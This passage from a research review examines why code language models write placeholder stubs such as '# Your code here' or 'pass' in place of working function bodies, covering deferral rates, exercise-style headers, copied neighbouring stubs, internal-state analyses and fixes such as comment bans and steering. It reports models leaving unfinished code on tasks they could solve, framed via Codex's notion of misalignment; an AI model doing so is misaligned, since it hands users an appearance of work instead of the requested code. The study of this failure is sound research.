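5. Compare the pass rates with and without the adapter. The difference is the share of programs that failed only because of the part of the frame that the adapter corrected.

The adapter needs testing too, since a faulty one could reject good code. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of code speed, builds a harness in each language from a LeetCode problem's signature. It tests the harness by running programs known to be correct or incorrect and comparing the verdicts with LeetCode's. If they disagree, it regenerates the test case until they match.

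In this invented example, the prompt asks for a plain function, `count_rises(nums)`, that counts the numbers in a list that are larger than the number just before them. Five answers come back:

```python
# A: the requested function
def count_rises(nums):
    return sum(b > a for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]))

# B: an unrequested solution class
class Solution:
    def countRises(self, nums):
        return sum(b > a for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]))

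# C: an extra parameter
def count_rises(nums, n):
    return sum(nums[i] > nums[i - 1] for i in range(1, n))

# D: a body that ignores its input
def count_rises(nums):
    return 0

# E: an unrequested class and the wrong task
class Solution:
    def countRises(self, nums):
        best = run = 1
        for a, b in zip(nums, nums[1:]):
            run = run + 1 if b > a else 1
            best = max(best, run)
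        return best
```

All five parse. The second step finds the unrequested classes in B and E and the extra parameter in C, and the third finds that D always returns 0. B and E then get this adapter:

```python
def count_rises(nums):
    return Solution().countRises(nums)
```

The harness runs three tests: `[1, 3, 2, 5]` should give 2, `[4, 4, 4]` should give 0, and `[1, 2, 3]` should give 2.

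| Answer | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A: requested function | pass | pass |
| B: unrequested class | error: no such function | pass |
| C: extra parameter | error: missing argument | error: missing argument |
| D: constant | fail (1 of 3 tests correct) | fail (1 of 3 tests correct) |
| E: unrequested class, wrong task | error: no such function | fail (1 of 3 tests correct) |

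The pass rate rises from 20% to 40%, because B's only fault was its frame. C would also pass if the adapter supplied the length of the list as `n`, but that requires guessing what `n` stands for, so such repairs are better reported separately. Another option is to put the full declaration in the prompt and generate a new answer, but this tests something different, because the new frame may change the body, as it did for Codex.

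E first fails with the same error as B, but it has a second fault. Its method solves a more familiar problem, finding the length of the longest rising stretch. Such double faults may be common. When Nogueira and colleagues showed models the errors in their programs and let them try again, 97.8% of the missing-public-class errors disappeared, but only 14.1% of the cases ended with a program that passed every test. The models could rewrite the whole program, so some of the remaining faults may have been new.

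## Exercise skeletons: placeholders written instead of solutions

Models also leave function bodies empty on short tasks, even when the prompt contains everything they need. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) inspected the programs their model wrote for HumanEval and found several that were effectively empty, with a body such as `pass` or the comment "Insert code here". They saw the same failure in every model they evaluated.

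*StarCoder: may the source be with you!* does not count the empty programs, but it tests a prefix meant to prevent them. The prefix, placed above every task, consists of a file name, `solutions/solution_1.py`, and a comment announcing the correct implementation of a code exercise. With it, StarCoder's pass@1 rose from 33.6% to 40.8%. The same text made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, the model that was fine-tuned to make StarCoder, and the comment alone lowered the score of CodeGen-16B-Mono. Some of StarCoder's gain may have come from better code in functions it would have attempted anyway.

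Later error studies recorded the same failure. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024) lists empty functions as one type of HumanEval error, and Wang and colleagues found that solutions containing only comments were among the most likely to fail every test. Neither study explains why a model would write such code.

In November 2026, Zhang, Yu and Zhang tested the explanation that models write placeholders because their training data includes student exercise sheets as well as finished programs. If the surrounding text looks like an exercise sheet, the most probable next line may be a placeholder.

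### Counting deferrals

Zhang, Yu and Zhang gave 24 open models from 13 families HumanEval's 164 tasks as completion prompts, with greedy decoding. They added two more models for experiments that needed only the first line of each function body. They counted a completion as a deferral if that line was a placeholder comment, a bare `#`, or one of the stubs `pass`, `...` and `raise NotImplementedError`. Three models often skipped the body because of how the prompt's last characters split into tokens, so the main counts cover 21 or 23 models.

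A text-matching rule identified the deferrals. To check it, one person and two language models labelled 213 different first lines without seeing the rule's answers. The rule matched the majority label on 209 lines and caught 77 of the 80 deferrals. All four errors were borderline cases between a placeholder and a useful remark. The rule is accurate enough for the large effects in the study, although the check counted each line once, however often it appeared in the outputs.

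A model can write a placeholder and then continue with working code, so a deferral is not always a failure. The rates below measure how often models open with a deferral, not how much accuracy they lose.

More than half of the 21 comparable models began at least 10% of their Python function bodies with a placeholder when given the plain HumanEval prompt, which has no other code or comments above the task. The table leaves out stubs and also gives rates for the tasks translated into three other languages.

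| Model | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrammarCoder-1.5B | 79.9% | 86.7% | 55.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemma4-4B | 38.4% | 34.2% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 34.8% | 6.3% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 29.9% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24.4% | 31.6% | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 23.2% | 66.5% | 34.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 20.7% | 31.0% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
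| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 14.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 34.2% | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 10.4% | 29.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 9.1% | 16.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 7.9% | 41.1% | 17.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCoder-1.5B | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
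| Qwen3-14B | 5.5% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 24.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3.0% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model's placeholder rate in one language doesn't reliably predict its rate in another. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote far more placeholders in Python than in Java, while Qwen3-8B-Instruct did the opposite. Most of the high Python rates are from small models, but the smallest Qwen3.5 model has one of the lowest.

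### One task in five files

Zhang, Yu and Zhang illustrate the effect with HumanEval's task 79, which asks for a function that converts a whole number to binary and puts the letters "db" at each end. For example, 15 becomes `db1111db` and 32 becomes `db100000db`, in the wording that MacPaw, a software company, reproduces in its Swift version of the benchmark. The task is easy. *ArchCode* (2024) prints a generated solution with a two-line body, shown here without its comments:

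```python
def decimal_to_binary(decimal):
    binary = bin(decimal)[2:]
    return 'db' + binary + 'db'
```

Python's `bin` function does the conversion, and `[2:]` removes the prefix `0b` that it adds.

Under the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote `# Your code here`, then `pass`, and failed the task. When the researchers blocked placeholder openings, it wrote a correct two-line body, which shows that it could do the task.

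They then put one other function above the task. After a finished function, the model wrote code. After a function with a stubbed body, it copied the stub. The second kind of file looks like this, with the docstrings shortened:

```python
def is_palindrome(text):
    """Description and examples."""
    # Your code here
    pass

def decimal_to_binary(decimal):
    """Description and examples."""
```

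The last two files have a single comment above the task and no other function. One comment introduces an exercise, and the other says that all the functions in the file are complete. Neither file contains a placeholder to copy. Across all 164 tasks and five wordings of each comment, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B deferred 51.6% of the time after exercise comments and 27.4% after comments describing finished code.

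### Copying the function above

For the full version of the neighbour test, Zhang, Yu and Zhang wrote three short functions, which count vowels, merge intervals and check for palindromes. They gave each one seven different bodies and placed it above every HumanEval task. The figures are medians over the 23 comparable models:

| Body of the function above | Deferral | Exact copy of its first line | A different form of deferral |
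|---|---|---|---|
| `# Your code here`, then `pass` | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| `# TODO: implement`, then `pass` | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| `pass` | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| `...` | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| No body | 30.7% | – | 30.7% |
| Finished code | 3.0% | – | 3.0% |

One stubbed function was enough to make models defer, and adding up to three more made no further difference. Even models that rarely deferred under the plain prompt were affected. Seed-Coder-8B went from never deferring to deferring on 98.2% of tasks, and Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 5.5% to 97.6%.

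The different stubs help to explain why. The models generally copied the stub they were shown, writing `raise NotImplementedError` after `raise NotImplementedError` and `...` after `...`. If a stubbed neighbour had only shown that the file was an exercise, the models would have written their usual placeholder at least some of the time, which under the plain prompt was `# Your code here`. GrammarCoder was the main exception, writing `# Your code here` after `...` on 57.7% of tasks.

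Zhang, Yu and Zhang conclude that the neighbour effect is copying. Copying clearly explains the placeholder's wording, but it doesn't quite settle why the model writes a placeholder at all. Programmers also tend to use one kind of stub throughout a file, so a model that had inferred both the type of file and its house style would produce the same table.

The row for a function with no body also suggests that copying isn't the only cause. Its rate is 30.7%, while the median rate under the plain prompt, calculated from the results for individual models, is only 12.2%. Zhang, Yu and Zhang describe the 30.7% as close to the plain-prompt rate, which is true of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. A bare signature and docstring may therefore be enough to weakly suggest an exercise file. Two models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and CodeLlama-7B, copied even the missing body, leaving their own function empty on at least 93%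 of tasks.

The copying persisted in further tests. On MBPP+, all 25 comparable models deferred at least 50 points more often after a stubbed function than after a finished one. With random sampling at temperature 0.8, three models still deferred 84.5 to 92.6 points more often after the stubbed function.

A benchmark can trigger this copying by accident. For problems that read from standard input, LiveCodeBench's completion prompt ends with `# YOUR CODE HERE`. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B repeated the line in all 67 of their completions. Larger models did so less often, with nine repeats from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and seven from Seed-Coder-8B.

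### File names and comments that suggest an exercise

Copying can't explain placeholders that appear when the prompt contains none. Zhang, Yu and Zhang therefore removed the neighbouring function and put a header of one or two comment lines above the task. Some headers suggested an exercise, such as `homework/hw3_starter.py` with a note to fill in the functions, and others suggested a reference solution, such as `solutions/reference.py` and `answer_key.py`.

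| Header | Median deferral |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| Neutral, such as `# utils.py` | 16.8% |
| Reference-style | 18.2% |
| Exercise-style | 61.8% |

All 23 models deferred more often after exercise headers than after reference headers, by a median of 37.6 points. (This is the median of the per-model differences, so it doesn't equal the difference between the two medians in the table.) The gap ranged from 13.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 71.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

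Reference headers didn't help in the same way, and labelling a file as a solution evidently doesn't reliably produce one. Only eight models deferred less often after reference headers than after a neutral header. Similarly, the solution-style text in the StarCoder paper raised one model's score, barely changed another's and lowered a third's.

Exercise headers often contain instructions as well as describing the file, so the models might have been responding to the instructions. This would be an odd way to respond, since one header tells the reader to implement every function. A note addressed to students could still suggest that the blanks are for someone else to fill. To separate the two influences, Zhang, Yu and Zhang compared pairs of headers that differ in one detail and contain no instruction:

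| Change to the header | Median change in deferral | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| `hw3/solution.py` to `hw3/starter.py` | +16.6 points | up in 23 |
| `project/utils.py` to `hw3/utils.py` | +16.9 points | up in 23 |
| "fully implemented" to "not implemented" | +22.0 points | up in 21, down in 2 |

The second pair is the most informative because its paths differ only in whether the file seems to belong to a homework assignment, and neither indicates whether the code is finished. So instructions can't be the whole explanation, although they may account for some of the larger gap between the full headers.

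In the third comparison, some models repeated the header's statement that the functions were unfinished, and the text-matching rule wrongly counted the repetition as a placeholder. When these repetitions are not counted, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B wrote placeholders less often after the "not implemented" header.

All the headers and neighbouring functions come from a small set that the researchers wrote themselves. But the gap between exercise and reference headers also appeared on MBPP+, with a median of 30.8 points, and in all three larger or chat-tuned models they tested separately.

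The format of the docstring mattered less. For 76 tasks, the researchers rewrote the examples as ordinary sentences, without the `>>>` that marks a Python session. Deferral rose in 15 of 23 models and fell in four, but the rise was statistically significant in only three models.

An earlier experiment found a similar effect from one word. OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, took 380 functions from public Python repositories in which a programmer had left a TODO comment admitting some fault. They had GitHub Copilot rewrite each function from its signature and docstring, then checked by eye whether the new code still had the fault. They tried three versions of the docstring:

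| Docstring | Functions without the fault |
|---|---|
| Original | 82 |
| With the TODO comment added | 66 |
| With the same comment, minus the word "TODO" | 99 |

Adding the comment brought the fault back in 29 of the 82 functions that had been free of it. In public code, a comment like "TODO: check divide by zero" usually sits beside code that lacks the check, even though a programmer might expect it to work as a request. Without "TODO", the same words read more like a description of what the function does. OBrien and colleagues used only Copilot's first suggestion for each prompt, so chance may explain some of the differences.

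### Filling a gap in the middle of a file

Code editors often send a model the text on both sides of the cursor. In this setting, known as fill-in-the-middle completion, code below the gap can also affect what the model writes. Zhang, Yu and Zhang tested four models on the first line of the missing body, counting an empty body as a deferral:

| Model | No other function | Finished function below | Stubbed function below | Finished function above | Stubbed function above |
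|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 1.2% | 0.0% | 27.4–49.4% | 2.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8.5% | 0.2% | 97.6–98.8% | 1.0% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.2% | 0.0% | 62.8–67.1% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 36.0% | 7.5% | 61.6–80.5% | 4.5% | 98.6% |

Exercise headers again led to more deferral than reference headers, with rates of 47.2% to 70.1% compared with 4.8% to 28.9%. Each range covers the three functions that the researchers placed below the gap.

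When the function body was marked as a gap to fill and the file had no other functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote a placeholder on only 1.2% of tasks, compared with 36.0% in ordinary completion. Marking the gap may suggest that code belongs there. Adding one stub below the gap undid much of that benefit. This matters for programmers who write a file as a series of empty functions and fill them in from the top, because each request includes the stubs below.

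Exact copying was less common than in ordinary completion. When the stubbed function above contained `# Your code here` and `pass`, the Qwen models often skipped the comment and wrote only `pass`. The researchers didn't run any of these completions against the tests.

### Real files from GitHub

A hand-written file containing one stub gives a model little other context. To study what happens in ordinary code, Zhang, Yu and Zhang used a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub. About 3% of the functions with docstrings had only `pass` or `raise NotImplementedError` as their body. Such stubs are often deliberate. For example, `raise NotImplementedError` commonly marks a method that subclasses are supposed to define.

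The stubs also clustered within files. A function was a stub 12.6% of the time if its file contained another stub, and 0.4% of the time if it didn't. A model therefore predicts these files more accurately if it expects more stubs after seeing one.

The researchers took 1,430 functions with a stub somewhere in the preceding 6,000 characters and 1,430 without. They gave the models the real text of each file up to the end of the function's docstring. With a stub above, the median model deferred or left the body empty on 34.5% of functions, compared with a true stub rate of 34.3%. Without one, the median model deferred on 1.1%.

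A model can match the overall rate and still defer on the wrong functions. Where the real body was code, a stub above it raised the median rate of false deferrals from 0.5% to 7.1%, and the rate rose in all 21 comparable models. A model with exactly these median rates would correctly leave most of the real stubs unfinished, but it would also wrongly defer on about 67 of the roughly 940 functions that contained code. Those errors would make up around one in seven of all its deferrals.

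The visible stub was the likely cause of the false deferrals. When the stub came later in the file, where the model couldn't see it, false deferrals stayed at 0.9%. If files with stubs had more false deferrals because their functions are harder to complete, the rate would probably have risen there too.

These results are a better guide to everyday editing than the rates above 90% on HumanEval. A real file has much more text showing what each function is for, and a stub can be far from the function the model is completing. But the close match with the true rate may be partly due to memorization. The models' first lines were identical to the real ones 40.6% of the time, and many of the files were probably in their training data.

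Zhang, Yu and Zhang did not test whole-repository generation. *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark for that task, also reports unfinished core modules and placeholder code that does nothing. Its analysis sorts errors by type, so it can't show whether nearby stubs led to them.

### When a likely continuation is the wrong answer

A programmer who asks an editor to complete a function nearly always wants a working body, even in a file full of stubs. Another stub may be the best prediction of what the file originally contained, but it is useless to that programmer.

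Chen and colleagues described this conflict when they introduced Codex in 2021. Its training rewarded it for continuing text as its training files did, whether or not the result helped the user. They therefore expected Codex to continue confused code with more confused code, even when it could do better. They proposed calling a model misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, provided that two conditions hold:

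- the model is capable of producing the preferred output;
- the model can distinguish situations where the user wants one output from situations where the user wants the other.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" describes a test in which three solved examples were placed above each HumanEval problem. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap was wider for larger models, and a comment asking for correct code helped only a little.

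Placeholders meet the first condition on at least some tasks, including the binary conversion. The second is harder to judge. The plain prompt is ambiguous, so even a model that can tell the two situations apart might not be able to tell which one applies. But models also deferred after headers that explicitly asked for every function to be implemented, and chat-tuned models that answered freely didn't defer at all.

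The effect of the headers tends to grow with model size, as the effect of buggy examples did with Codex. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the gap between exercise and reference headers was 20.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 24.1 at 1.5 billion, 44.8 at 3 billion, 43.4 at 7 billion and 64.4 at 14 billion. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models deferred less often than the smaller ones under the plain prompt but had larger gaps, so a model that rarely defers by default may still do so under an exercise header. This comparison covers only one family, and the researchers didn't set out to test the effect of size.

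### Are the deferred tasks too difficult?

Models may write placeholders because they can't solve the task. Zhang, Yu and Zhang tested this in three models. To measure a model's ability on each task, they placed a finished function above the task, which nearly eliminates placeholders, and checked whether any of ten sampled solutions passed. They compared this ability with the probability of a placeholder under the plain prompt, on a logarithmic scale.

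The models' ability explained only 8% to 15% of the variation in how likely a placeholder was. Four surface features of the prompt explained 33% to 47%: the length of the docstring, the number of `>>>` examples, the number of function definitions and whether the prompt contained an import. The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets four measures against one. Some of the four may also reflect difficulty, since a longer docstring often describes a harder task.

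The researchers also looked at the tasks on which each model had deferred, and counted those that it solved at least half the time once a finished function was present:

| Model | Deferred tasks | Solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 59 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 19 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 47 | 9 |

So the models deferred on some tasks they could do, but they couldn't reliably solve most of the tasks they deferred. Difficulty probably has some influence on which functions get a placeholder, but it can't explain the neighbour and header results, because the tasks stayed the same while the share deferred rose from a few percent to nearly all.

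### Where "Your code here" comes from

The default placeholder is harder to explain than the copied one. None of the 23,617 functions with docstrings in the GitHub sample opened with a placeholder comment, which puts the true rate in such files below about 0.013%. But Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B opened 34.8% of the function bodies it wrote for HumanEval with one. A model that reproduced the comment's frequency in public code would almost never write it.

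One possible explanation is that HumanEval prompts look much more like exercises than typical GitHub functions do. A comment can be very rare overall and still be common after a short, self-contained task with a docstring and worked examples. The sample may also have missed the most relevant files. Its creators had removed near-duplicates, which would include many copies of the same course template. It also contained only Python files, while teachers often set exercises in Jupyter notebooks, which StarCoder's training data included.

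Zhang, Yu and Zhang leave open why the models write placeholders by default, because most of the models' training data is not public. StarCoder's developers trained it on a public dataset, so researchers could search that dataset, including the notebooks, for exercise-like prompts and count how many continue with a placeholder. They could then train two small models, one with those files and one without, and compare how often each writes "Your code here".

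## How the model chooses a placeholder, what it costs and what removes it

### The cost in accuracy

A placeholder lowers pass@1 only if the model would otherwise have solved the task. To measure this effect, Zhang, Yu and Zhang reran HumanEval with placeholder openings blocked. Whenever a function body opened with a placeholder comment, the decoding program went back and made the model write something else. It still allowed other comments.

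| Model | Bodies opening with a placeholder | pass@1 | Change with placeholders blocked | Tasks gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrammarCoder-1.5B | 79.9% | 5.5% | +21.3 points | 35 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 34.8% | 42.7% | +7.3 points | 14 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 14.0% | 59.1% | +5.5 points | 9 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 56.1% | +2.4 points | 6 / 2 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 23.2% | 32.9% | +2.4 points | 5 / 1 |
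| Gemma4-4B | 38.4% | 34.1% | +1.8 points | 7 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24.4% | 29.3% | +1.8 points | 3 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 29.9% | 28.7% | −0.6 points | 2 / 3 |

The first three gains are the only statistically significant ones in the study. With 164 tasks, a real improvement of two points would be easy to miss. Pooling 21 models gives a clear overall gain, but without those three models the effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

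Most placeholders made no difference to the result. Across 20 models, there were 505 cases in which a model deferred under the plain prompt, and blocking placeholders turned a failure into a pass in only 67 of them. In the other cases, the model either passed despite the placeholder or still failed when placeholders were blocked. Of the 95 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B got wrong by default, 65 had a comment followed by wrong code, so most of its failures were not due to an empty body.

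Deleting the TODO comments from finished programs left pass@1 unchanged, because Python ignores comments. The damage comes from the code the model writes after the comment. Blocking random tokens didn't help either, so the gain from blocking comments wasn't just a side effect of interfering with decoding.

Zhang, Yu and Zhang also wrote the first line of each body themselves and let the model continue. The table shows the change in pass@1, in points:

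| First line supplied | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty `#` | −15.9 | −18.3 | – |
| A comment with a generic plan | −26.2 | −32.3 | – |
| A comment describing the algorithm in one sentence | +9.1 | +6.7 | +9.1 |
| The first line of a correct solution | +25.6 | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| The same line as a comment | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.9 |
| The same line after `# Verified approach:` | −12.8 | −23.2 | −10.4 |

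The large gains from a correct first line are unsurprising, because that line gives away part of the answer. The last row contains the same correct line, but the label in front of it led the models to keep writing comments. Between 73 and 118 of the 164 completions, depending on the model, never reached a line of code. A comment that described the algorithm raised all three scores, although the gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was not significant, so a ban on all comments would block useful ones too.

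### Reading the choice inside the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called a state, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the state after the last layer. Zhang, Yu and Zhang examined the states at the point where the function body begins.

The logit lens reads an intermediate state by treating it as the final one and calculating token probabilities from it. On tasks where Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote a placeholder, this method gave tokens that open a comment 3% of the probability at layer 18 and tokens that begin working code 54%. The two were level at layer 20, and comment tokens later peaked at 77%. In three other models, the probability of comment tokens also rose sharply only in the last third of the layers.

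The logit lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in a form the output step doesn't use. A linear probe tests for such information directly. It is a classifier that multiplies each number in a state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Given one late-layer state that preceded a comment and one that preceded code, the probe distinguished them about 99% of the time.

A probe shows that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Zhang, Yu and Zhang therefore took the average difference between comment states and code states and added it to states where the model was about to write code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this flipped 68 of 131 functions and cut pass@1 by 19.5 points, while a random change of matching size flipped only four. That is good evidence that the difference affects the output. The evidence from the 1.5-billion-parameter model is much weaker, because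 the edit flipped 26 of 98 functions and the random change flipped 20.

The same edit had a different effect on Qwen3-8B-Instruct, producing 29 explanatory comments and only four placeholders, with no change in pass@1. In that model, at least, the direction seems to separate comments from code rather than deferrals from solutions.

### How headers and neighbouring functions take effect

The header and the neighbouring function both change how often a model defers, but they could do so through different parts of the network. The researchers looked for these parts using activation patching, which involves copying an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checking how far the second run's output moves towards the first's. They copied states from a run with a finished neighbour into a run with a stubbed one, and from a run with a reference header into a run with an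 exercise header. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the first line of a correct solution over `# Your code here`.

The table gives the layer at which patching the end of the prompt recovered half, and then 90%, of the difference between the two runs:

| Model | Header: half | Header: 90% | Neighbour: half | Neighbour: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 15 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
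| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17 | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 12 | 21 | 13 | 22 |

The header's influence reached the end of the prompt slightly earlier than the neighbour's. In the smaller Qwen model, most of the header's influence had arrived there before comment tokens became likely.

Patching shows when information is present but not how it got there, which researchers can test with an attention knock-out. Attention is the mechanism by which the state at one position draws on states at earlier positions. Researchers cut some of these links and measure how much of an effect disappears. Cutting attention to the header in the first half of the layers removed 77% to 87% of the header's effect. For the neighbour, the second half mattered more. Cutting attention to its body in those layers removed 92% of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 83% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The result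 was less clear-cut in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, where cutting attention removed 55% of the effect in the second half and 39% in the first.

The header knock-out cut links from every later position, whereas the neighbour knock-out cut only those from the end of the prompt. The researchers also describe the split into halves as exploratory. However, a separate test supports the same conclusion. Moving the states along a direction associated with placeholders more than closed the gap between exercise and reference headers, but closed at most 23% of the gap between stubbed and finished neighbours. The copying results alone could not rule out that a stubbed neighbour works mainly by marking the file as an exercise, but this test is evidence against that idea.

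Each layer has many attention heads, which draw on earlier text independently. The best-known kind of copying head is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever came next more likely, so after "A B ... A" it favours "B". Induction heads played only a small part in copying the stub. Among the 12 heads with the largest individual effects in each model, only one or two behaved as induction heads when tested on a repeated random sequence. Induction heads accounted for 7% to 13% of the positive effects of single heads.

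Many attention heads contributed to the copying. Knocking out the 16 that attended most to the neighbour's body removed 58% of the copying effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 39% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 28% in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Random sets of 16 heads from the same layers removed at most 4%. Part of the influence then passed through three other heads, which raised the probability of comment tokens. Much of the effect remains unexplained, especially in DeepSeek-Coder, and nobody has repeated these tests on a model above 7 billion parameters.

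### Comment bans and steering

The simplest way to remove placeholders is to ban every token that opens a comment. This raised pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B by 8.5 points, only slightly more than banning placeholders alone. The full ban also caused some previously solved tasks to fail, seven on Seed-Coder-8B and six on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Banning only placeholders caused no such failures on either model.

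Steering changes the model's internal states instead of its vocabulary. In one version, a probe estimates at the start of each statement how likely the model is to write a comment. If the estimate *p* reaches a threshold, the program subtracts the comment direction *d* from the state *h*:

*h* ← *h* − α*d*, if *p* ≥ τ,

where α sets the strength of the edit and τ is the threshold, 0.5 in the main results. The model can still write a comment if it has other reasons to. A second version uses whitespace rather than a probe to choose where to edit. The table gives changes in pass@1 on HumanEval, in points:

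| Model | pass@1 | Probe-gated steering | Whitespace-gated steering | All comments banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.2% | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 29.3% | +2.4 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 42.1% | +5.5 | +6.1 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 45.7% | +17.7 | +19.5 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.8% | +1.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 68.3% | +4.3 | +5.5 | 0.0 |
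| Seed-Coder-8B | 78.7% | −1.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

Steering scored significantly higher than the full ban on the two general-purpose tests with instruction-tuned Qwen models, by 8.5 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.5 on Qwen3-8B-Instruct. Under the full ban, Qwen3-8B-Instruct solved 13 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 13 it had previously solved by using comments to work through the problem. Steering avoided six of those failures, but its gain over the unmodified model could still be due to chance (p = 0.093).

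The largest gain also needs some caution. Steering raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct from 45.7% to 65.2%. In the separate harness used for the placeholder-only ban, the same model started at 59.1%, and the ban raised it to 64.6%. Scores from different harnesses aren't strictly comparable, but the similar final scores suggest that steering may have little advantage over blocking placeholders. When they tested steering, Zhang, Yu and Zhang compared it only with the full ban. They also chose some of the steering settings after trying several, which tends to inflate the reported gains.

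On the harder BigCodeBench tasks, none of the differences between steering and the ban was significant. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the ban lowered pass@1 by 2.0 points, probe-gated steering raised it by 1.4 and whitespace-gated steering lowered it by 4.7.

A third version first classifies the whole prompt and steers the model only if the prompt resembles an exercise file. Adding this version to a ban on deferral openings improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 10.4 points under an exercise header, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B by 7.9 points below a function stubbed with `...`. It did not reliably improve results on the other exercise-like prompts.

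Changing the prompt is easier than either method. Putting a finished function above the task nearly eliminates placeholders, but it also changes solutions that were already correct. Across 20 models, it fixed 78 tasks where a model had written a placeholder, but broke 246 that a model had already solved.

### A false gain on LiveCodeBench

Banning comments at first seemed to work far better on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval. It raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench's easy problems by 20.9 points, equivalent to 14 more correct answers out of 67.

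Zhang, Yu and Zhang traced the gain to the last line of the benchmark's prompt, `# YOUR CODE HERE`. The two smallest models had copied this placeholder every time, and the ban stopped them.

When the researchers removed the line, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 35.8% with and without the ban. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved none of the problems either way, so its result can't show whether the ban helps. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained two tasks, or 3.0 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore excluded LiveCodeBench from their evidence for the ban. The audit also means small completion models' low scores on these problems may partly reflect the prompt.

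### Chat prompts

Chat-tuned models were much less likely to defer. Zhang, Yu and Zhang tested three in two ways. In the prefilled version, they placed the code prompt at the start of the model's answer, so the model had to continue it. In the free version, the model wrote the whole answer itself. The table gives deferral rates on HumanEval:

| Model | Prefilled, no other function | Prefilled, stubbed function above | Free answer, stubbed function above |
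|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 0.6% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0.0% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The stub still had an effect when the answer began with code, but a smaller one than in ordinary completion. Exercise headers barely mattered. When the models answered freely, they wrote the requested function and also filled in the stubbed one above it in 90.7% to 98.8% of answers. In a chat, the models evidently treated the stub as unfinished work rather than as a pattern to continue.

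This result covers short functions that the models wrote from scratch. In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained about missing code in a different setting.

### "Lazy" GPT-4 Turbo

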